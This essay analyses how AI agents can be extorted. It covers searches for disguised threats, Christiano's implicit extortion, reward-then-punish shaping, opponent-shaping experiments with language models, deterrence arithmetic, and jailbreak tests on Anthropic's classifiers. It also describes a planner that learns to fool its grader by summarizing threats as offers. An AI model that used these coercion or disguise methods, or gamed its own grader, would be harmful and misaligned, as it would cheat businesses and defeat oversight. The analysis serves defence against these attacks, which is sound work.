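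An extortionist can use the same method, because the training needed no human labels, only a target to practise on and a measure of the money gained. If somebody trained a small model to get concessions from a downloadable agent, the small model's benchmark scores would not show how good it had become at getting them.

### More time to think

If a target can't be replaced, giving it longer to reason about each message might still help. Liu and colleagues tested five models as buyers, with and without reasoning, against the ordinary seller. The last two columns show how often each buyer offered more than its budget.

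| Buyer | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning | Over budget without | Over budget with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.354 | 0.402 | 0.8% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.261 | 0.324 | 1.6% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.286 | 0.234 | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −0.063 | 0.117 | 9.8% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | −0.218 | −0.007 | 25.4% | 6.3% |

Reasoning reduced overspending in all five models and raised the score in four. The two weakest models gained the most, largely because they stopped breaking their own limits. GPT-5.4 improved only slightly, including against the insulting seller, where its score rose from 0.089 to 0.126. Similarly, when Liang and Xu gave GPT-5.2 more reasoning effort during a negotiation, it reached agreement sooner, but its share of the profit didn't change detectably.

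Extra thinking seems to help most when the agent already has the information it needs to find the answer, such as a budget and a price. It could help an agent notice that a consultant's forecasts only come true for shops that don't pay. But the agent can't work out by thinking alone whether the angry reviewers exist. The shop also has to do more extra thinking than the extortionist, because it must think harder about every message it receives, including the honest ones, while the extortionist has to think only about its own.

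### Cheaper search against an old target

The gap also changes with time, even if the shop changes nothing. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games such as chess. That price fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

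The fall is fastest when a level of performance is new, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to about 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower general figure of 5- to 10-fold a year and cites other estimates from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance.

To see what this does to a search, suppose that the shop's agent misjudges one independent idea in a million, and that writing and testing an idea costs a cent today. A counterparty with $100 to spend can try 10,000 ideas. If the shop keeps the same agent, the counterparty's chance of finding at least one that works grows as follows:

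| Years later | Ideas for $100 (13-fold yearly fall) | Chance of success | Ideas for $100 (4.7-fold yearly fall) | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 1% | 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 | 130,000 | 12% | 47,000 | 5% |
| 2 | 1.69 million | 82% | 220,900 | 20% |
| 3 | 22 million | over 99.9% | 1.04 million | 65% |

If prices fall at the faster rate, an error rate of one in a million looks excellent in the first year but is nearly useless by the third. At the slower rate, it remains useful for perhaps two years longer.

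The table probably exaggerates the danger by assuming that a cheaper model keeps producing independent ideas, when a model of fixed ability is more likely to run out of them and start rewording. But it also understates the danger to the shop, because the counterparty can spend the same $100 on a better model each year, and so get new kinds of ideas as well as more of them. The prices are also for exam questions and games, and the cost of finding a good disguise may fall faster or more slowly.

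An extortionist may not need to pay a provider for a capable model. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the best models of any kind. An agent built on one year's leading model could therefore face an equally capable model the next year, run by an extortionist at home, where no company can see its output.

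The owner also benefits from falling prices. For what last year's agent cost, the owner can buy a more capable one, or pay for their own search and train the agent on the results. Replacing the agent also makes the wordings that the counterparty tested on the old one less reliable.

Being able to write drafts easily helps the counterparty only if it has a copy of the agent to test them on. If it can test only on the live agent, and the shop reads no more than five messages a week from a new sender, how easily it can write drafts hardly matters. The counterparty has to choose its five messages well, which takes skill at modelling the target, and it risks the owner seeing each one.

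## Coercion that does not appear in a message

A counterparty that searches for better wording can often also change the situation the words describe, or act without writing anything. Suppose the shop's agent had a message classifier that always gave the label a careful person would give after reading the same text. A counterparty could still coerce the agent by changing facts that the text leaves out.

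### The photographer

In Armstrong's example, a photographer takes a picture of an adulterous couple and sells it to them for a lot of money. His letter might read, "Pay $500 or the picture goes to a magazine." If he followed the couple around to get the picture, this is plainly blackmail.

Now suppose he was photographing a street market and the couple happened to walk through the background. The letter is then an offer, because he would have sold the picture to the magazine anyway and refusing leaves the couple where they would have been if he had never thought of writing to them. Armstrong asks whether an unreasonable fee would make a difference. Measured against that baseline, a fee of $10,000 only makes it a bad offer. The photographer's other plans for the picture matter more. If he would otherwise have deleted it, the letter is a threat even though he took the picture by chance.

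Suppose instead that he spends his evenings photographing couples outside hotels where they meet in secret, because he earns extra cash by selling the pictures back to them. He never knows who will walk past, so each picture is still partly luck. But the letter is a threat, because he would not have been there to take the picture if he had expected no couple to pay.

In Armstrong's last variant, the photographer has no such plan. He works near the hotels out of habit and only later thinks of writing to the couple. Photographers who work elsewhere can't make a living, so they change jobs, and only the ones near the hotels are left. This photographer would have taken the picture and sold it to the magazine whatever he expected from the couple, which makes the letter an offer. But if couples were known never to pay, he would have gone out of business too, and couples would be better off, so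 the letter is a threat by the reputation test. The two tests give different results here, although they gave the same results for the false reviews and the advertisement.

That variant describes a trained AI agent rather well, though it sounds contrived for people. Wang and colleagues used a search that kept whichever instructions earned the most. An agent produced by such a search may create problems and charge for solving them without ever having expected anything, because the versions that did so made more money. A more sensible baseline for such an agent is what training would have produced if targets never paid.

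The letter has the same words in every variant, so a classifier that sees only the letter will get some variants wrong, however good its training.

### Arranging the harm first

The shop's extortionist can use this. In January it writes fifty false reviews and schedules them for March. In March it writes to the shop, posing as a reputation firm: "Fifty false reviews of your shop go up tomorrow, and we can stop them for $100." If the agent checks, it finds that the reviews exist and that the firm can stop them, which is also what it would find if the firm were honest.

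Acting early hides the threat and also makes it more credible. Normally, the target can refuse and hope the counterparty backs down to save the $20 it would cost to carry out the threat. But these reviews publish automatically, and by March the counterparty has already spent the $20, so a firm refusal can no longer protect the shop. A reputation for refusing helps only if the counterparty knew about it in January.

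The counterparty pays for the harm at every shop, including those that refuse. At $20 a shop, it loses money unless at least one shop in five pays the $100.

One commenter on Armstrong's post compared an insurer with a protection racket. An insurer may vividly describe what a fire would do to your house, but it doesn't make a fire more likely. A protection racket has to burn down some houses, or at least become able to. The two could send the same letter, and you could tell them apart only by the history of the fires.

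People may disagree about the baseline even when they know the history. A group of small business owners sued the review site Yelp, alleging that it manipulated reviews, and wrote some bad ones itself, to make them buy advertising. In 2014 a US appeals court upheld the dismissal of their case. According to Justia's summary, *Levitt v. Yelp! Inc., No. 11-17676 (9th Cir. 2014)*, the court held that threatening economic harm is extortion only if the victim already had a right to be free of that harm, or if the other side had no right to charge for its service. The businesses had no right to good reviews on Yelp's site, so the court considered the alleged pressure "at most, hard bargaining" (quoted in Mondaq's *ninth circuit knocks down unfair competition case against yelp*). It also found that the owners had given too few facts to support the claim that Yelp wrote bad reviews. Yelp had never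 directly threatened the businesses, according to a post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Ninth Circuit Says Yelp Doesn't Extort Businesses* (2014).

The court never had to decide whether Yelp did any of this, but it used what a business has a right to as its baseline, not what would have happened anyway. If a review site did hide good reviews to sell advertising, a business that refused to buy would be worse off than if the site had never expected it to pay. That is a threat under the definition used for the shop, but an agent trained on court rulings would learn a different concept.

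### Punishment without a threat

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano coined the term *implicit extortion* for punishing a target's refusals without ever threatening it. In his most blatant example, a counterparty asks for $100 every day and launches a cyberattack on each day that the target doesn't pay. A person would immediately recognize this as extortion, but a simple reinforcement-learning agent, which tries different actions and repeats those that turned out well, would learn only that paying works best.

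Subtler versions might fool a person too. Suppose somebody secretly organizes a smear campaign every time a company changes its product. The company may be unable to tell the campaign from real complaints by customers who hate the changes, and it will start changing the product less.

If the shop's counterparty posts false reviews every week and sends a polite note with them offering advertising for $100, a perfect classifier will pass the note because it contains no threat. The classifier would also have missed the punishments in the tests by Smith and colleagues, because reviewers learned of them through system alerts.

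Christiano worked through an example in which punishing is very inefficient. The counterparty asks for $100 ten times. The target has learned to pay but still refuses once, because learning agents occasionally experiment. Punishing that refusal costs the counterparty $500 and does only $150 of damage. The counterparty collects $900, spends $500 and keeps $400. Refusing costs the target $150 and paying costs it $100, so it keeps learning to pay. It loses $1,050 in total, and would have lost nothing if the counterparty had not expected to profit from making the demands.

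To find the break-even point, let b be what the counterparty gains from a payment, k what a punishment costs it, and ε the share of demands that the target refuses. The average profit per demand is

(1 − ε) × b − ε × k

which is positive when b/k is greater than ε/(1 − ε). The right-hand side is the number of refusals per payment. With b = $100 and k = $500, b/k is 0.2, so the counterparty breaks even when the target refuses one demand in six: five payments bring in $500, and one punishment costs $500.

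Christiano's own condition is that extortion can make a profit if payment efficiency times destructive efficiency is greater than ε. *Payment efficiency* is the counterparty's gain from a payment divided by the target's cost, and this ratio is 1 for cash. *Destructive efficiency* is the damage a punishment does divided by its cost to the counterparty, and this ratio is 150/500 = 0.3 here. The product of the two is what b/k would be if the counterparty raised its demand to $150, the most the target would pay to avoid the punishment.

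Comparing the product with ε instead of ε/(1 − ε) is an approximation. The difference is tiny when refusals are rare (at ε = 1%, the exact figure is 1.01%), but at higher rates the approximation can give the wrong answer. For example, if the product is 0.3 and the target refuses a quarter of the demands, extortion loses money, because three payments of $150 bring in $450 and the punishment costs $500. The approximation wrongly predicts a profit, since 0.3 is greater than 0.25. Extortion actually stops being profitable at a refusal rate of about 23%. Christiano also thought that destructive efficiency is often above 1, and that extortion is then possible whatever ε is. The second claim is slightly too strong, because with a product of exactly 1 the counterparty loses money once the target refuses more than half the time.

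The shop is much easier to extort than the target in this example, because false reviews cost the counterparty only $20. With b/k = 5, the counterparty profits if the shop pays more than one time in six.

### Starting with rewards

The profit of $400 comes after the target has learned to pay. Before that, the counterparty has to punish nearly every time. This is what 100 demands bring in at different stages, with Christiano's figures of $100 and $500:

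| Refusals | Payments | Cost of punishing | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | $500 | $47,500 | −$47,000 |
| 25 | $7,500 | $12,500 | −$5,000 |
| 10 | $9,000 | $5,000 | $4,000 |
| 1 | $9,900 | $500 | $9,400 |

Christiano answers that the counterparty can start with rewards. It pays the target $20 every time the target sends $10. Once the target does this regularly, the counterparty lowers its payment towards $10, always leaving the target a small profit so that the habit gets stronger. Then it begins to punish the target for not sending money, and reduces the reward further as the punishment grows. A reinforcement-learning agent responds to the difference between the outcomes of two actions, so earning $10 by sending the money affects it in the same way as avoiding a loss of $10.

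In the first phase there is no threat to detect, because the target really is better off agreeing and nothing bad happens if it refuses. By the time the harm starts, the target is already in the habit of agreeing.

Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, found the same sequence in an experiment with a friendlier purpose. Two simple learning agents played games in which each was tempted to cheat the other, and a third agent, the planner, could add to or subtract from their scores. The planner aimed to raise the players' total score, with a small penalty for the size of its interventions. It began by rewarding cooperation. Once cooperation was common, punishing the rare cheat took less intervention overall, so the planner learned to punish instead of reward, and the total size of its interventions fell towards zero.

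Nobody had told the planner to use this order. It arose because few rewards are needed while the wanted action is rare, and few punishments are needed once it is common. One commenter on the paper observed that the same method could just as easily teach an agent to hand over daily protection money. The players were about as simple as learners can be, though. Each had a single number that set how often it cooperated, and the planner anticipated how they would learn.

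### Why the target can't just ignore such patterns

The shop's agent would miss many useful things if it defended itself by learning nothing from patterns it can't explain. For example, it may find that orders fall when the product photos have a dark background, or that a supplier delivers late after public holidays, without ever discovering why. Christiano describes the vulnerable procedure as learning an opaque causal model and using it to make decisions. An agent that gave this up would be at a serious disadvantage, because many processes are too complicated to model explicitly.

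Using a more sophisticated agent doesn't remove the problem either. An agent that plans ahead with a model of the world will learn that not buying advertising causes bad reviews, so it will plan to buy advertising. A commitment never to give in to extortion won't help, because the agent sees only a correlation. Experience won't correct the mistake, because the main harm of paying is that it attracts more extortion, and this can take longer to show up than the agent takes to adjust its behaviour.

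People have some protection because they can be vindictive and they get cautious when they think somebody may be manipulating them. This only helps if they suspect something. Christiano's example of how it fails is a social network that subtly punishes users for staying away, for instance by showing them less approval from others.

### What learning agents did in experiments

Implicit extortion requires the two sides to meet repeatedly, the target to adapt, and the counterparty to be patient enough to bear losses until the target does. If the shop's agent keeps a log of past weeks and reads it before deciding, it can adapt, and so may be vulnerable, even if its weights are fixed, as they are in most language models in use.

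*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) tested this with small networks that played the prisoner's dilemma 100 times in a row. In each round, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Defecting always earns a player more in that round, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The researchers trained one network against many different opponents, so that it learned to work out during a game whom it was facing and choose the best response. Then they froze its weights and trained a second network against it. Because the first network could adapt to its opponent, the second was able to learn to extort it, pushing it into cooperating on unfair terms.

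*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) used a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, for both players. The players could communicate only through their moves. One, an ordinary learner, retrained after every 20 rounds to improve its own score. The other, the "shaper", trained on a longer timescale, so it could learn how its moves changed its opponent. In the prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners ended up defecting, and each scored 1 point per round. Against the shaper, the ordinary learner scored 0.10 and the shaper 3.96. The learner would have scored at least 1 by always defecting.

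The game closest to extortion was Chicken, where two drivers head toward each other and the one who swerves loses, but a crash is worst for both. The shaper drove straight from early in training, and its opponent learned to swerve. The shaper averaged 2.98 points and the opponent 1.01. Two ordinary learners averaged 2 each, because either could end up swerving. These are toy games with two moves, and the researchers did not test larger models.

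Models that were prompted but not trained further gave mixed results. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) had five open models play 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against fixed strategies, some generous and some extortionate. The two models without a reasoning step, a Llama and a Gemma model, cooperated about as often with extortionists as with generous partners, and the Llama model cooperated more after its partner had betrayed it. Of the three reasoning models, Qwen3-8B cooperated 53 percentage points less with extortionists than with generous partners, a DeepSeek model cooperated 33 points less, and Olmo cooperated with both at nearly the same rate.

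The reasoning models seem to have resisted partly because they were short-sighted. In their written reasoning, they often worked out the payoffs of a single round, where defecting is always better. An agent that counted only this week's money would also resist the shop's extortionist, since refusing saves $100 now and the reviews come later, but it would never invest in anything. Looking further ahead doesn't have to make a model easier to extort. When Jung and colleagues reminded Qwen3-8B to think about the whole game, it cooperated more with generous partners and still quickly stopped cooperating with extortionists.

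Foresight made a target easier to influence in Tran and Yu's *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026). Small language models learned to set prices against a scripted rival that copied their last price, so it matched every price cut. Agents that took later profits into account learned to keep prices at the monopoly level, while agents that considered only the current period undercut the rival until prices reached the competitive level. The result shows that a language model can learn to avoid an action because of what follows it, even when no message explains the connection, although copying a competitor's price isn't extortion.

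Tran and Yu's other experiments suggest that learning to punish is harder than learning to avoid punishment. Another scripted rival kept undercutting the agent unless a costly price war stopped it. The war would have been worth the cost, but none of the language models learned to use it unaided. In each of the main training runs, the models tried it only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 replies to the rival's cuts. When the researchers forced a price war in a tenth of the replies, the agents learned to use it, but mostly in situations like those where it had been forced.

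Agents in a simulated market may have learned to punish on their own. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026) describes ten pairs of trading agents that had trained together. When the researchers forced one agent to depart from its usual trades, the other sold earlier than usual, which lowered the price the first agent received. This is consistent with punishment, but an agent that only expected prices to fall might also sell early.

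The difficulty of discovering punishment as a tactic gives the shop little protection, because an extortionist already knows the tactic and can write a short script that posts a bad review after each refusal. Implicit extortion takes skill mainly to set up, and a person or a capable model could do that once for thousands of shops.

The need for patience and repeated contact is a more serious obstacle. A counterparty that can't wait through the unprofitable months has to find a target that already pays, and one that writes to the shop only once can't teach it anything. An agent that keeps no memory from one week to the next can't learn to pay either. But if its developer reviews the results every few months and trains the next version on whatever worked, later versions can slowly learn to pay. If a thousand shops use the same agent and the developer pools their data, a counterparty could even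 teach the agent by punishing each shop once.

### Whether it evens out

Christiano regards implicit extortion as one more kind of conflict, not as an existential risk. It wastes resources, but he thinks it should "wash out in the long run" because every agent can do it, so no side gains a lasting advantage.

Experiments partly support this for agents that are equally able to extort. Weis and colleagues took two networks that had learned to extort and trained them against each other. Each tried to push the other into cooperating, and both ended up cooperating. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) had found the same in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, with agents that account for how their opponents learn. But when they trained a group of only such agents from the start, it got stuck in mutual defection. Cooperation emerged only if the group also contained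 simpler learners, which the learning-aware agents extorted.

The shop can't extort the counterparty in return. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) mentions that a target could in principle overcome extortion by realizing that its opponent can also change, and punishing it. To do that, the target must know who its opponent is and have some way to hurt it. The shop has a public name and reviews that matter to it, but the counterparty may be a set of throwaway accounts.

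A commenter raised a similar doubt about AI in general. If developers can align only agents that learn from short-term results, while other people build agents that plan for the long term, the long-term planners could extort the aligned agents, and influence would shift towards the planners. Christiano agreed that such a difference could shift influence, but thought this problem had little to do with extortion in particular. He softened his claim from "should wash out" to "doesn't seem to have a big effect".

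## When an imprecise concept is good enough

Someone who searches long enough will probably find a message that the shop's agent misjudges. But an extortionist wants money, and if extortionists lose money on average by threatening the shop, the agent's remaining mistakes may do little harm.

### How often the agent can give in

The break-even calculation for implicit extortion also applies to open threats, once it includes the cost of the search. Suppose a counterparty always carries out its threats. It gains G when the target concedes and pays the execution cost C when the target refuses. Either way, it has already spent S on finding its message. If the target concedes with probability q, its concession rate, a threat earns on average

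q × G − (1 − q) × C − S

Threatening is unprofitable when this is below zero, which means

q < (C + S) / (G + C)

The model is only an illustration, but it gives an idea of how many mistakes an agent can afford. If the demand is $100, the concession rate has to stay below these limits:

| Cost of carrying out the threat | Limit if search is free | Limit if search costs $10 per threat |
|---|---|---|
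| $50 | 33% | 40% |
| $20 | 17% | 25% |
| $2 | 2% | 12% |

If carrying out a threat costs $50, the agent can give in to almost a third of all threats and extortion still won't be profitable. At $20, the cost of the false reviews, the limit is one in six, as it was for implicit extortion. In the tests by Smith and colleagues, reviewers approved about one time in seven after a threat, though many of those approvals may have had nothing to do with the threat. An agent that gave in that often would be barely safe at $20. It would be far from safe at $2, which may be closer to the real cost when a script writes the reviews.

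The execution cost also depends on who else sees the threat carried out. *Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions that signals to other people can push the players' decisions in either direction, especially when threats recur. If a batch of false reviews costs $20 but frightens other shops into paying an extra $15, its net cost is $5, and the limit drops from 17% to about 5%. If the batch instead alerts the review site, which then closes the counterparty's other accounts, both the cost and the limit rise.

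A counterparty that only bluffs spends nothing on carrying out threats. If searching for bluffs that work is also free, it profits from any concession rate above zero, so no realistic threat concept will deter it. But the shop loses nothing when its agent refuses a bluff. An agent that pays 1% of the time loses an average of $1 per bluff, which is tolerable unless thousands arrive.

### The rate after the search

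The q in the formula is the concession rate for the message the counterparty actually sends. Suppose the owner tests the agent on a thousand ordinary extortion messages and it pays ten times, a rate of 1%, far below the limit of 17%. A counterparty then spends $10 per threat on drafting and testing, and finds a wording that gets the agent to pay 60% of the time. The extra $10 raises the limit to only 25%, so each threat earns the counterparty $42 on average. The owner's 1% is correct for ordinary messages, but this counterparty would never send those.

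The formula also shows the value of searching for a better wording. Each extra percentage point of q adds a hundredth of G + C to the profit from a threat, or $1.20 when C is $20. A wording that raises q by five points adds only $6 against a single shop, which wouldn't pay a person for an hour's work. If a thousand shops run the same agent, the gain is $6,000, because all of them can get the same message.

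Suppose a search costs $5,000. It isn't worth running for one shop, because the extortionist can get at most $100 from that shop. Spread over 50 shops, the search costs $100 per shop, and the extortionist breaks even only if every shop pays. Over 1,000 shops it costs $5 per shop, and the limit is 21%. Over 100,000 shops it costs 5 cents per shop, and the limit is practically the same as if the search were free. The search also gets cheaper every year.

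A widely used agent therefore has to be more accurate than a rarely used one to be equally safe. But its developer's cost of looking for disguises and training against them is also spread over all those shops.

### Just above the limit

Being almost good enough can be worse than it sounds. These are the average results of one threat at different concession rates, when the counterparty pays $20 to carry it out, search is free, and the false reviews do $500 of damage:

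| Concession rate | Counterparty's profit | Shop's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | −$2 | $440 |
| 20% | +$4 | $420 |
| 50% | +$40 | $300 |
| 100% | +$100 | $100 |

At 15%, a counterparty that knows the rate won't make the threat, so the shop's expected loss of $440 never arises. At 20% it will, for an average gain of $4, and the shop loses $420. An agent that refuses four threats out of five thus loses over four times as much per threat as an agent that always pays, because the counterparty carries out the threats that the agent refuses. (The agent that always pays would presumably get many more threats.)

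In reality the threshold is less sharp. Counterparties have different costs, so every improvement in the agent deters a few more of them. They also don't know the exact rate, and someone who overestimates it will threaten a shop that isn't worth threatening. But the table still suggests that most of the benefit comes from deterring threats, rather than from a small gain each time the agent recognizes one.

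Getting under the limit may also make the shop lose some good deals. Suppose the shop receives 100 honest offers a year worth $200 each, and the owner can lower the concession rate from 20% to 15% only by making the agent more suspicious, so that it turns away three more honest offers a year, at a cost of $600. This is worth doing if the shop would otherwise get two threats a year, which would cost it $840, but not if it would get only one. The owner could also set the concession rate directly, with a rule for how often to pay, instead of letting the concept's errors determine it.

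### Settling on a default

Armstrong's remark that people need some default more than they need exactly the right one suggests that a crude rule can make up for an imprecise concept. Suppose all the shops in a town announce that they never pay strangers over reviews. An extortionist who knows the rule has no reason to send them a demand. The rule also shuts out an honest firm that charges $100 to get a stranger's false reviews removed, but that firm knows the rule too and can sell its service to the review site instead.

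One commenter on Armstrong's post suggested that such a default should copy the result the parties would reach by bargaining, so that nobody has to spend money on bargaining. For instance, if photographers can avoid the trouble over pictures of secret couples more cheaply than the couples can, the law should hold the photographers liable. Another commenter objected that people often can't predict what the bargain would be. For example, it wasn't obvious beforehand that the Soviet missiles would leave Cuba.

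Armstrong's argument depends on everyone knowing what the default is. A learned threat concept also has a boundary, but it lies in the model's weights, and neither the developer nor an honest advertiser can say where. Only a counterparty with a copy of the agent and time to probe it might find out. Armstrong's argument therefore supports a default that the shop announces in plain words more than it supports a fuzzy concept. But the announced default has the usual weakness of a crude rule, since an extortionist who can't demand money over reviews may demand it over late deliveries.

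### Vague laws against clever people

Courts often face clever opponents, and they often rely on deliberately vague words such as "reasonable" or "abusive". Lawyers call a vague requirement like this a *standard*, as opposed to a precise *rule*. In tax law, standards may be harder to get around than rules, as the legal scholar David Weisbach and others have argued. Governments wrote one targeted rule after another, and taxpayers found a way around the wording of each. In 1995 the US Treasury tried a standard, a general regulation against abuse.

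If that is right, the vagueness of a learned concept might be an advantage. A counterparty could easily evade a programmer's list of forbidden phrases by rewording its threat, but a model's classification of the whole message doesn't rely on a list that can be evaded this way.

A legal standard may be hard to evade because of when its content is set, rather than because it is vague. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by timing. A rule gets its content before people act, and a standard gets it only afterwards, when a court looks at what they did. Kaplow treats this timing as separate from a law's complexity. Under a standard, a taxpayer with a new scheme has to guess what a future judge will think of it, and can't submit a thousand variants and keep the one the judge approves.

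By this definition, the shop's agent has a rule, because its weights already determine how it will react to any message. The rule is very complicated, and nobody has written it down. It is vague to the agent's owner, but a counterparty with a copy of the agent can find out in advance how it will react. An agent that the developer retrains often is a little more like a court.

Unlike an agent, a judge can also order the counterparty to hand over its records, which would show who set up the fifty reviewer accounts. The judge can then penalize a failed attempt at evasion. When an extortionist's disguise fails against an agent, usually the only consequence is that the message is rejected, unless the shop blocks or reports the sender.

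Vague standards have problems even in court. Anti-abuse doctrines in tax law are mostly lists of factors for a judge to weigh. Choi argues in *The substantive canons of tax law* that judges have applied them inconsistently, that the resulting confusion is a problem in itself, and that it has weakened the barriers against abusive schemes. Kaplow's analysis also suggests that people are more likely to follow a rule they can easily work out than a standard that gets its content later. Deterrence needs this predictability, and an honest advertiser who can't tell how the agent will react may not write at all.

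### Whether "threat" is a natural category

A concept can have disputed borderline cases and still be the right one. People disagree about whether some large shrubs are trees, but hardly anyone mistakes a lamp post for a tree. If the concept of a threat is similar, a capable model might learn it well from imperfect examples.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth makes a general argument of this kind in *Alignment By Default*. A simulation of every molecule in a forest would contain everything there is to know about trees, but nobody could easily point to the part of it that means "tree". In neural networks, by contrast, researchers have found that the concept often corresponds to a single neuron, or to one direction in the activity of a few neurons, even when the network learned only to predict its data. Wentworth explains this by arguing that "tree" is a *natural abstraction*. It keeps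 the information that affects things far away and leaves out details that don't, such as the position of each cell, so it should be useful to many different networks.

Threats seem a reasonable candidate for a learned concept. Kidnappers, playground bullies and governments all make them, and knowing that a proposal is a threat helps you predict a good deal about what will happen next, such as whether the recipient will resent it or call the police. The category also has a simple core. One commenter on Armstrong's post suggested asking whether you would regret having met the other party. You would regret meeting someone who created a problem to sell you relief from it, but not a trader who sold you something you badly needed.

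Wentworth was less optimistic about the next step, getting the system to act on the concept. He gave a 70% chance that a broad class of systems will learn a simple representation of human values. If that happens, he gave only a 10 to 20% chance that further training will make a system use this representation and so end up aligned. The examples people supply are always a stand-in for what they want, and the system may learn the stand-in. For the system to use the natural concept instead, the examples have to be good enough to point to it but too noisy to reveal how people produced them. Wentworth acknowledged that it may be impossible to meet both conditions.

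Threat labels are noisy, and some of the errors are systematic. If raters follow guidance that counts any bad consequence of refusing as a threat, they will label the bank's letter about repossession a threat every time. A capable model can learn that pattern as easily as the real distinction. The models that gave in to pointless threats in Oesterheld and colleagues' early trials may have learned a similar pattern. Those models were old, and a current one may well draw the distinction correctly when asked, but it may still not use it when deciding whether to give in.

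A more recent and more mathematical version of the idea makes the difficulty with threats easier to see. *Natural Latents* (2025) works out when one agent can be sure of translating a concept into another agent's terms. Take two observations, X₁ and X₂. In the exact case, the concept has to satisfy two conditions:

- Each observation is enough on its own to determine the concept, so that it equals f₁(X₁) and also f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.
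- Once you know the concept, neither observation tells you anything more about the other.

Let X₁ be the message and X₂ the history behind it. The photographer's letter had the same words whether it was a threat or an offer, so no function of the message alone can distinguish the two. "Threat" therefore fails the first condition for this pair of observations. It might pass for another pair, such as two independent records of who hired the reviewers, but an agent that reads messages doesn't usually have such records.

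Most useful concepts satisfy the conditions only approximately, and "threat" may do so in ordinary mail, where extortionists tend to write differently from honest firms. But the approximation is good only for data in which a demand's wording reflects its history. A counterparty changes the data and breaks that link when it writes its demand in the words of an honest firm.

### Small errors

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, questions whether an AI's values have to be exactly right to avoid disaster. Human values differ from person to person, and the same person might reach different values after two different periods of reflection, so some distance from your own values must be acceptable. Grace argues that the distance left after training therefore has to be small enough, not zero. More data should make it smaller.

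Grace uses computer-generated faces to answer some writers' argument that human values are fragile because leaving out one component, such as boredom, would ruin the result. She replies that a face without a nose also looks terrible, but networks that learn from photographs almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory is more likely to make that kind of mistake.

The comparison works for ordinary messages. An agent that has read millions of negotiations won't forget that threats involve harm. But the faces Grace looked at were typical outputs of a network, and nobody had searched for the worst one. She mentions once seeing a face made of neon green goo and guesses that developers could make such failures very rare, but a counterparty would search for them. The image classifiers that sorted ordinary photographs almost perfectly also had a small d when nobody chose the pictures,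 yet they couldn't sort attacked photographs at all.

Small differences in values may matter more under strong optimization. AI Impacts' *argument for ai x risk from variance in human values* compares classical utilitarians, who want to increase happiness and reduce suffering, with negative utilitarians, who care about suffering. The two have very similar minds, but given unlimited power, one would aim for a universe full of bliss and the other for an empty one. In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) argue that existing work answers Grace's objections, or that the objections don't apply to a slightly different version of the argument for catastrophe.

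How hard a counterparty optimizes against a threat concept depends on how much money is at stake. Nobody applies unlimited power to get $100 out of a shop, so Grace's point that small errors can be acceptable is easier to defend here than for an AI that controls the future. Grace also notes that particularly evil people mostly behave tolerably because it isn't in their interest to do otherwise. The deterrence inequality works the same way. She adds that incentives probably keep fewer kinds of values in check when the agent is more capable. For the shop, d is small enough if the concession rate stays below the limit after a search. The owner can measure this, at least for the searches they can afford to run.

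### An agent that doesn't search for its own mistakes

Some designs create an opponent inside the agent. Suppose one part of an AI, the planner, proposes plans solely to get high grades from another part, the grader. In essays from 2022, the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that the planner will look for plans that fool the grader, and that no grader will withstand this once the planner is clever enough.

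Turner thinks a person's values are thousands of small influences on decisions, each active in certain situations, rather than a score to be maximized. Someone who likes candy has a habit of reaching for it when hungry and another of planning trips to the shop. If one of these habits disappeared, the person would still like candy. And because candy lovers want candy, they have no reason to search for a thought that would trick them into believing they have some. A thoughtful agent will also avoid situations that distort its judgement. Turner's example is a man who is kind everywhere except in one vacation home, where he loses his temper. If he knows this about himself, he will avoid the home.

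The shop's owner could build the agent so that its purchasing part earns credit for every deal that gets past a separate threat classifier and also writes the summaries that the classifier reads. That part may learn to summarize threats as offers. An agent that doesn't want to be extorted has no motive to do this, so its concept of a threat doesn't have to withstand the agent's own attempts to get around it.

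Turner accepts that an outsider, such as the counterparty, could feed a misleading input to an agent with good values. He claims only that the agent wouldn't choose a plan in which it fools itself. Having many small influences protects the agent when a few of them fail at random, but not when an opponent pushes them all in one direction, as the example of the 10,000 weak features showed. One reader of Turner's essays also pointed out that a grader could have the same protection, since one that averages over a billion patterns will work just as well without a few of them.

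Turner's argument offers some indirect help against an outside search. The man who avoids the vacation home doesn't need to know exactly what sets him off. Similarly, an agent that knows it is easily misled by stories about third parties could decline to act on any such story from a stranger, or pass it to the owner. It would only need to know its weaknesses by type, but it would also need to notice when one of them applied. That takes another learned concept, though perhaps a simpler one than "threat".

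### Classifiers that have held up

The most direct evidence that a learned concept can survive determined attack comes from classifiers that Anthropic trained on written standards. The classifiers are meant to stop Anthropic's models from giving seriously dangerous help, for example with biological or chemical weapons. Testers tried to find a *universal jailbreak*, a single strategy that works for many forbidden questions.

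Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that a prototype withstood thousands of hours of attempts by human testers to break it, but refused too many harmless requests. An updated version increased refusals by only 0.38% and did about as well on machine-generated tests. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that participants found one universal jailbreak when Anthropic offered the public a reward for breaking the system.

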